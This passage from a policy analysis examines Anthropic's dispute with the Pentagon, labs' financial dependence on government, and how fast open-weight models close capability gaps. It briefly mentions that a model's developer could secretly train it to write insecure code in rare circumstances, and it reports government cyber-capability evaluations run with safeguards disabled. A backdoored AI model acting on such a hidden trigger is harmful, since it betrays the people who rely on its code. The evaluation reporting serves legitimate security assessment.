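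The government's supporters reply that no military can let a supplier veto lawful operations. Thayer, one of these supporters, accepts that officials cannot end judicial review simply by mentioning national security. But if a model refuses a task during an operation, soldiers suffer the consequences rather than the lab.

That is a convincing reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could do so. A Just Security article on judicial deference similarly argues that courts have strong reasons to respect a judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but fewer reasons to defer when officials use a security label to punish public advocacy.

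The government has a reason to want more than the right to cancel its own contract. Other contractors' products also contained Claude, and cancelling Anthropic's agreement would not have removed it from them. Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude, so the Pentagon's concern deserves more weight than she gave it. The Pentagon could have addressed that concern with a clause forbidding Claude in anything delivered to the military, which is close to what the designation under the 2018 law achieves.

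A military's need for reliable tools does not justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in unrelated work, or barring the National Endowment for the Arts from designing a website with it. Yet most of the pressure on Anthropic came from these measures, because they threatened business far larger than its Pentagon contract. A military that gave up such measures would lose some leverage over its current suppliers, but future suppliers would have less reason to charge more to cover the risk of facing them.

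## How much a lab depends on government, and how that changes

Government contracts bring in very little of most frontier labs' revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15% of that revenue. In the quarter when the two sides signed, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, and $25 million would have been 1.8% of it. The lab's dependence on this contract fell by more than nine-tenths in a year because the rest of its business grew.

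The next table makes the same comparison for all four labs, assuming that Google's and xAI's agreements also ran for two years. The revenue figures for OpenAI and xAI come from press reports because neither company published accounts at the time.

| Company | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, third quarter of 2025 | About $0.4 billion | About 23% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
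| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2025 | About $400 billion | 0.025% |

Only xAI stood to earn a large share of its income from Pentagon contracts, and it has since become part of SpaceX, which is many times bigger. Google had the least to gain but still signed a classified agreement over the objections of hundreds of its staff. The money therefore explains little about why labs accept the Pentagon's terms.

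The ceiling leaves out sales through integrators, cloud companies and other agencies. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court in March 2026 that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue at risk in the near term. Even $500 million would be 1.5% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile based partly on the company's share-sale filing, reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in that period. It also gives Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. That is around $2 billion, so enforcing its rules against all its customers could cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

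### What else a lab needs from government

A lab depends on the government indirectly through companies that deal with both, some of which are the lab's customers. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Microsoft could separate the two kinds of work, but a company that sells mainly to the military has little other work to use Claude for.

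Suppliers were a more serious weakness for Anthropic, because a lab can replace lost customers over time but cannot serve anyone without computers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and sells Anthropic chips it cannot do without. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have ended those sales. Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which rent computers to Anthropic, are also military contractors. Carrying out the threat would therefore have cost several of the Pentagon's own suppliers billions of dollars in sales, which made it less credible.

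A dispute with the government can also make a lab's investors nervous. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 venture investors by the time of the ban, half of it in the previous month. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought the designation might create difficulties for the company (Estrada, 2026, *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*). A lab that must raise money every few months cannot easily wait out a long dispute, because each new investor will ask how it will end.

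A company needs a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to declare its registration effective before it can sell shares to the public. The SEC reviews a company's disclosures, not its merit as an investment, but a delay can still be expensive. In early March the SEC obeyed the president's order and told staff to "pull Claude off the website", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the SEC did not block Anthropic's listing in November. The administration either never considered using this power or decided against it.

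Going public changes how investors can put pressure on a lab. Bad news from Washington now affects Anthropic's share price within minutes, and with it the wealth of staff who hold shares. But outside shareholders cannot force the company to settle. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners hold mostly non-voting shares. Anthropic's managers can therefore hold out against the government even if the share price falls, unless the founders or the trustees lose patience.

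Export permission matters more than most of the other ways a lab depends on government. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that export restrictions like those of June 2026 could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) treated the government's power to shut down a lab's products as a difficulty for the planned share sale. That power could also make foreign customers wary of relying on an American model, even if they have no quarrel with the lab.

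Labs also need permits for power lines, generators and some building sites, though state and local authorities issue many of these. They need protection from theft too. Labs can hire guards and security engineers, but only a government can run counter-intelligence operations, prosecute spies or impose sanctions on a foreign company that benefits from stolen parameters. A government can't easily threaten to withdraw this protection, because letting a foreign rival steal a leading model would harm the government as well as the lab.

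### What Anthropic said it would lose, and what happened

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, Babu and Thomas reported that day. They also forecast a loss of 50–100% of revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. The estimates assumed that the full ban would stand, and Rao's figure for the whole business accounted for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible. Anthropic was asking a judge for emergency help, so it had a strong incentive to include all plausible losses.

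The court's record of actual harm is shorter. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Other business customers made anxious enquiries, but these were not cancelled orders. The court did not calculate the total loss.

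Anthropic's revenue grew quickly after the designation. Sacra puts it at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but the ban's timing doesn't fit the slowdown well, because the California court had blocked its broadest parts in March. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The shortage of computing capacity and the withdrawal of two models in June may also have slowed growth.

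Anthropic may have lost revenue because of the dispute despite its rapid growth. A loss of $3 billion by the end of September would mean that it earned $33.2 billion in nine months instead of $36.2 billion. That 8% shortfall would not be noticeable in a company whose revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year. But the March forecast has not been tested, because the injunction stopped the full ban after four weeks.

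Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity probably reduced its loss when a contractor left, because another customer could use the capacity that the contractor had freed. A lab with idle machines would have lost the contractor's whole payment. In the pricing formula, L, the other business a lab loses if talks fail, is therefore smaller when demand exceeds supply, even if just as many customers leave.

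The dispute also brought in new users. Fortune reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and that Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in over 20 countries. If 1% of seven million new users paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would take in about $17 million. At 5%, it would take in $84 million, which is close to the maximum value of its Pentagon contract averaged per year. Anthropic has not published the share of new users who pay, and some of them would have signed up anyway.

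By September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In its prospectus, the company said more cautiously that it "may experience material revenue losses". Companies often describe risks this way even after some harm has occurred, because lawyers draft the warnings to cover every outcome. Neither statement comes with a calculation outsiders could check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company expected some customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The cost of that protection would not appear as lost revenue.

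Investors kept putting money into Anthropic during the dispute. They valued it at $380 billion in February, before the ban, and invested another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May, while the designation was still in dispute. The November IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97 even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors may have thought that the dispute would end or that the government's business was too small to matter, and they might have paid more without the dispute.

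Anthropic lost some contracts and a great deal of management time because of the designation, and may have lost billions of dollars, but the evidence suggests that this did not come close to crippling the company. Other labs could not have known this in the spring, when they were deciding whether to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Selling to agencies for a dollar

In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration announced that four AI labs would offer their models to federal agencies nearly free. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and Anthropic offered Claude for the same price. Google charged 47 cents for Gemini, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months of Grok.

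Such low prices make sense if a lab expects to earn more later. Federal staff who learn one model may want to keep it, and the lab learns from their requests what agencies need. Having a federal customer also reassures banks and hospitals, which have strict security rules. Once one lab had made such an offer, the others risked losing the whole market if they charged the normal price. The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, so a lab that offered a low price could also win goodwill with officials who regulate it.

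A low introductory price makes an agency dependent on a lab only as switching costs build up. At Anthropic's standard business price of $20 per seat a month, billed annually, an agency with 10,000 staff would pay $2.4 million a year. Suppose that after a year of nearly free use, moving to another model would cost the agency $300 per person in training and lost time, or $3 million in total. If a rival still offers its model for $1, the lab can charge up to about $1.5 million a year before the agency would save money within two years by switching. The lab could charge the full price only if rivals raised theirs too or switching became more expensive.

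Competition between the four offers worked against the strategy. An agency that could have every model for less than $3 had no reason to choose just one, and staff who use several models find it easy to give one up. Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after the president's order. The Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet know how much it relied on Claude. The civilian agencies' speed does not prove that the change was painless, but the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude from its classified networks. Agencies depended on the model much more where people had built software around it than where they had a cheap chat window.

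The offers can also make a lab more dependent on government. Before it earns anything, it has to hire staff to sell to agencies, pay for security approvals and set aside computing power. If agencies get used to paying $1, the lab must either keep losing money or explain a very large price rise to a customer that can also regulate it.

### The obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon's study of multinational firms, describes how a company can lose its power over a government. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the first agreement goes out of date as soon as the investment succeeds. His main examples were mines and oilfields. Before a foreign company digs a mine, the host government needs its money and skill, and offers low taxes to attract it. Once the mine is working, the company cannot move it, local officials have learned how the business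 runs, and the original terms look too generous. The government then raises taxes or takes a share of the ownership.

For example, a mine might cost 100 to dig and then earn 30 a year above its running costs for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company needs to keep 10 a year to recover its 100, so before digging it would accept a tax of up to 20 a year. After digging, it would keep the mine open under any tax below 30, since closing it would not bring back the 100.

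Part of Anthropic's history fits this pattern closely. The Pentagon demanded new terms only after the company had gone through 18 months of security vetting and trained Claude Gov. The plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil prompted the demand, so the timing does not show that officials waited until the investment was complete. But Anthropic could not recover what it had spent, and it had more to lose by leaving than it would have two years earlier.

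The theory fits the model itself badly. A mine keeps producing ore for whoever holds it, but an installed model falls further behind newer ones each month. A government that seized a lab's current parameters would still need the lab's researchers to train the next version, so each new model gives the lab another chance to bargain. Vernon recognised that companies with fast-changing technology keep their power for longer, and the political scientist Stephen Kobrin later found little sign that companies' bargaining power declined over time in manufacturing, in contrast to mining and oil. If progress slowed and an old model were good enough for most tasks, a lab would be more likely to lose bargaining power after installing its model, as the theory predicts.

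The government also makes investments it cannot recover. Each workflow that officials build around Claude makes leaving more expensive, which is what a $1 price is meant to do. Both sides' sunk costs then grow together, and the stronger side is the one that has invested less relative to what it can afford to lose. The Pentagon bore the expense of leaving in 2026. Vernon's account, in which the host government gradually becomes the stronger side, omits the possibility that both sides become locked in.

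The theory applies best to data centres. A finished building with its own power supply cannot move to another country. Anthropic is shifting from short rentals to its own infrastructure to cut costs. Authorities that welcomed the project can later raise taxes, limit its electricity or add conditions to a permit. The most extreme outcome in Vernon's cases was nationalisation, which Nolan lists among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The risk is hard to estimate, but a lab with most of its wealth in buildings would be an easier target than one whose wealth is its researchers, who can resign.

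### SpaceX as a comparison

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, shows how dependence between a company and the US government can reverse. It began as the weaker party. NASA chose it in 2006 to develop a cargo service for the International Space Station, and in December 2008 gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 deliveries. Its first three rockets had failed, and Musk has said the company was nearly bankrupt, so it might not have survived without that contract.

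By 2025 the government relied heavily on SpaceX. The company carried NASA's astronauts to the station, launched many of the military's satellites and ran Starlink, a satellite internet service that armed forces use where they have no other connection. Musk said in June 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion of SpaceX's expected $15.5 billion in revenue that year, or 7%. Military work added to that, so SpaceX still earned a much larger share of its income from the government than Anthropic did.

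During a public quarrel that month, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts to save money. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the capsule that carries the astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and judged most of them too important to cancel. Neither threat was credible for long, because carrying it out would have greatly damaged the side that made it.

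Eight months later the president carried out a similar threat against Anthropic. The main difference was that the government had more substitutes for Anthropic than for SpaceX. In 2025 only SpaceX's spacecraft, among American ones, regularly carried crews to the station. Boeing had won a contract to build one on the same day as SpaceX in 2014, but its capsule was still not in regular service. In February 2026 the Pentagon had three other frontier labs under contract, and OpenAI signed for classified networks on the day the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Even if Claude was better, replacing it would take months rather than a decade.

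SpaceX has less bargaining power where rivals exist. In April 2025 the Pentagon assigned 28 of 54 planned military launches to SpaceX and the other 26 to two competitors. The government could move some of SpaceX's launches to those competitors, although slowly and at a higher price.

SpaceX also has more physical control over its service than Anthropic had over Claude. NASA cannot fly a Dragon without SpaceX's staff, so Musk could have stopped the service at once. The Pentagon kept using its installed copies of Claude through a war after breaking with Anthropic. A lab that serves a model from its own systems has control closer to SpaceX's, but the government may still be able to switch to a rival within days.

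SpaceX used public money to build a product that it later sold widely. Anthropic had private investors and commercial customers first, so it never depended on government in the same way early on and had less need to make itself essential to any agency. The lesson of SpaceX for a lab is that size and a good product give little protection on their own. To discourage a government from carrying out a threat, a lab needs a product that nobody else can supply in time.

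SpaceX has held both positions since it acquired xAI. Officials who depend on its rockets may hesitate to punish it over Grok's usage terms, but Musk may also make concessions on Grok to protect much larger launch contracts. There is no public evidence yet of either effect.

### What would change a lab's dependence

A fall in profit margins makes any loss of customers more dangerous. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable costs, fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third. If its costs stayed fixed, losing 15% of its revenue would eliminate that profit, compared with 19% a quarter earlier. Cheaper rivals could reduce margins further, and a lab in that position may value a steady government contract out of proportion to its size.

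Customers who can leave quickly add to the danger. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion, less than three months' sales, while its computing commitments run for years. Because the company has to keep winning most of its income, a government that frightened customers for even a few months could do serious harm. But its five largest customers produced only about a quarter of revenue, and some 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in a year.

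When debt finances a lab's chips, more companies have an interest in the lab and the government getting along. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chip designer Broadcom. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom could face a large bill. Broadcom therefore has equally good reasons to urge Anthropic to settle a dispute and to lobby the government against harsh sanctions.

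Cash strengthens a lab's bargaining position. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of its computing commitments at the current rate even if it earned nothing. A lab with such reserves can wait longer for a deal, which increases its share of the gains when each round of bargaining takes time. The November share sale adds to these reserves, although part of the money went to existing shareholders who sold.

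As a lab builds its own data centers, their location will matter more. If they are on a military base, the government could refuse to renew the lease unless the lab accepts new usage terms. Spreading them across private sites in several states would keep any single landlord from having that power, but the lab may pay more for electricity and wait longer for permits.

Growing commercial sales have done the most to free labs from dependence on any one agency's budget. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Foreign sales spread the risk further, which helps if a dispute with the government scares off American contractors. But a lab that earns half its revenue abroad puts that half at stake when it asks for export permission. Commercial growth can therefore give the government more leverage as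 a regulator even as the lab needs it less as a customer.

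## How fast cheaper and open-weight models catch up

The best open-weight model is usually about as good as the best commercial model of four to eight months earlier. Estimates of this lag depend on which tests researchers use and how they decide that one model has caught up with another. A military buyer faces a longer lag than other users because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

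### Measuring the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. In the same period, the best open-weight model scored 8 points below the leader, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

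Epoch AI uses a lenient rule to decide when an open-weight model has caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the model as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. If the model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. A rough check gives a similar lag, since the leading score rises by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and a gap of 8 points therefore equals about seven months of progress.

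Benchmarks can also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which raises its score more than its general ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a large effect of this kind when it tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about two months behind the leading models, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

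The US government is not neutral about Chinese models, but CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores. *How far behind are open models*, a separate comparison across 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models lagging by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones.

Governments have paid most attention to cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on cyber skills and one released six months earlier on overall ability. Later results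 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page show slightly longer lags.

| Tester and date | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
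| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Several | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber results suggest that it was shrinking by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months, for 2023 to October 2025, to four. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concluded in a joint report that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an unnamed American lab, which had found Z.ai's newest model about as good at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) as a version of Anthropic's Mythos from five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, probably the same model, does not support such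 a firm conclusion.

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models on general sale. Labs also have stronger models they have not released, and a government may get access to some of them, as the NSA did with Mythos. For a customer with that access, open-weight models are further behind than the table shows.

For ordinary conversation the difference is much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and DeepSeek's had 1,424, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. An office that mainly drafts emails might hardly notice switching from one to the other, but the gap widens on long tasks where one mistake can spoil everything after it.

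### The test of Kimi K3

The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its parameters 11 days later. Moonshot compared it to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the expert Chris McGuire thought it was probably the best open-weight model available.

The British and American AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, released a month before Kimi K3, reached step 11.

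Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. In a second test, the models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

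The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. A customer using the public versions would meet more refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so for some users the practical gap between it and the American models may be smaller than the scores suggest.

The samples are also small. With one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Its overall cyber rating came from the 41 exploit tasks alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tests. The simulated network had a deliberate route to the target, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that an open-weight model can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network on its own, but much less reliably than the leading closed models can. They are little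 evidence of how it would do against a military network, or at summarising intelligence reports.

### The falling cost of a given score

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms account for about a threefold drop. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $1 now would cost 10 cents in a year and about 3 cents in 18 months.

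Other estimates vary widely. The paper cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price per token (a word or part of a word) may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Part of the measured fall may be illusory. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

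Some of the cheap models are closed and American. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7 on Epoch AI's index in March 2026, almost as high as the company's flagship GPT-5 seven months earlier. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The saving was much greater against a large closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost for V4 Pro at 28 cents.

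These are commercial prices, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that leading Chinese developers are operating at a heavy loss with state support. If a government runs a downloaded model on a classified network with older chips and few users, each answer may cost far more than in a busy commercial data centre.

### How other labs catch up

Published research is the simplest way for labs to catch up. When a lab explains a new design in a paper, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. This works in both directions between US and Chinese labs. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US Congress's commission on China (USCC), reports that Chinese labs developed methods of designing and training models that are now standard across the industry. Know-how also spreads when researchers change employers.

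Chips are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, computing performance that cost $100 million would cost about $67 million a year later.

More efficient training saves much more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 but calls that figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the computing. Some of the saving may come from tuning to benchmarks or copying a stronger model's answers.

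Such copying is called distillation. A developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026) describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer pays for each difficult answer once and can reuse it in every later training run.

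Distillation is generally legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' output to train competitors. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect answers on a large scale.

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave, and nobody has published a measurement that separates the causes. Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because a student model still needs a good design and a lot of computing, and it rarely learns everything its teacher can do.

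### What slows them down

The leading labs keep raising the cost of matching them. The computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have become cheaper. US export controls have left Chinese labs short of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

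Chinese companies had got round US chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to these overseas chips entirely (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

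Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. With a release every six months, the newest model is three months old on average. With a release every year, it is six months old on average, so the average lag would grow by about three months. The effect would be smaller if other labs released strong open-weight models in between.

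American labs have also made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, in November. An anonymous source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. This is some evidence that distillation matters to at least one leading Chinese lab. Z.ai responded with GLM-5.4, which has a quarter of the planned model's parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. A shortage of computing can thus lead a lab to build more efficient models, which helps it catch up.

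Companies may also stop releasing the weights of their best models. Meta became known for its open-weight Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

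### Which open-weight models a military may use

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek. It also bars contractors from using such AI for Pentagon work, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The law provides for the Pentagon to consider excluding other developers from China and certain other countries.

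The ban does not name Moonshot or Z.ai. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list mainly restricts what American companies may export to listed firms and does not by itself forbid downloading their models. Even so, a Pentagon security office is very unlikely to approve either company's models for sensitive work. Running a model on an isolated network stops it from sending data to China, but its developer could still have trained it to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests might miss this.

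A ban on models is also hard to enforce. A company can download a Chinese model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the buyer may never learn where it came from. The Pentagon's contractors had trouble finding Claude in their systems even though it had not been renamed.

The remaining models are mostly American and European. The table gives their May 2026 scores on Epoch AI's index, with three other models for comparison.

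| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI, US | April 2026 | No | 159.4 |
| Muse Spark | Meta, US | April 2026 | No | 155.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | April 2026 | Yes | 151.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | Yes | 140.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral, France | April 2024 | Yes | 121.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | April 2026 | Yes, with limits on use | None |

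Kimi K2.6 was about 8 points behind the leader, and gpt-oss-120b about 19. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal about 7 and 16 months. A buyer that had to replace Kimi with gpt-oss would more than double its lag.

Sixteen months is probably too pessimistic for American open-weight models as a group. OpenAI's model was nine months old, and its score could plausibly be anywhere from 135 to 148. Newer models may do better, including Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which came out in March 2026 according to longform.social. Mistral has released stronger models since Mixtral. But the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that the United States still had no open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance.

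Other closed models were much closer to the leader. In May 2026 the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within 5 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about four months of progress at the usual pace. For a US agency that could buy from any of these labs, the closest permitted substitute for one American lab's model was another American lab's.

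## What catching up does to the bargain

A lag of a few months matters little to an office that translates letters, but it may matter a lot to a team that defends networks. The pricing formula, *p* = C + ½(G + S − L), can reflect this difference if G, the capability gap, depends on time.

### From months to money

Let *g* be the amount by which better models raise the value of a task each year, and *m* the number of months by which the buyer's best substitute lags the leading model. The substitute does today what the leader did *m* months ago, so a buyer who takes it forgoes *m* months of progress:

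G = *g* × *m*/12.

The figures below are invented and use the same units as the earlier examples. The lab's cost C is 10, the switching cost S is 20, and the other business at risk, L, is 0.

| Situation | *g* | *m* | G | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, long lag | 40 | 9 | 30 | 35 |
| Fast progress, short lag | 40 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Very fast progress, short lag | 120 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
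| Better models add nothing | 0 | Any | 0 | 20 |

Shortening the lag from nine months to three lowers the price from 35 to 25. If progress then becomes three times as fast, the price returns to 35, and the lab has as much leverage as it had with a nine-month lead. In the last row, the lag makes no difference, and the lab earns more than its costs only because switching is expensive.

The examples so far assume that the substitute costs as much to supply as the lab's model, but open-weight models are often much cheaper. If the substitute sells at 2 instead of 10, the most the buyer will pay falls by 8 and the agreed price by 4. In the first row the price drops from 35 to 31, which is still about three times the lab's cost. In the last row it drops from 20 to 16. If the agency in that row has also prepared for a switch, so that S is only 5, it will pay at most 7, which is less than the lab's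 cost of 10, so the lab cannot sell to it. Cheap models can therefore take away a lab's routine work, but they do not by themselves end its leverage over a buyer who needs the frontier, as long as the lab keeps improving its model. If it stopped, a rival nine months behind would catch up in nine months.

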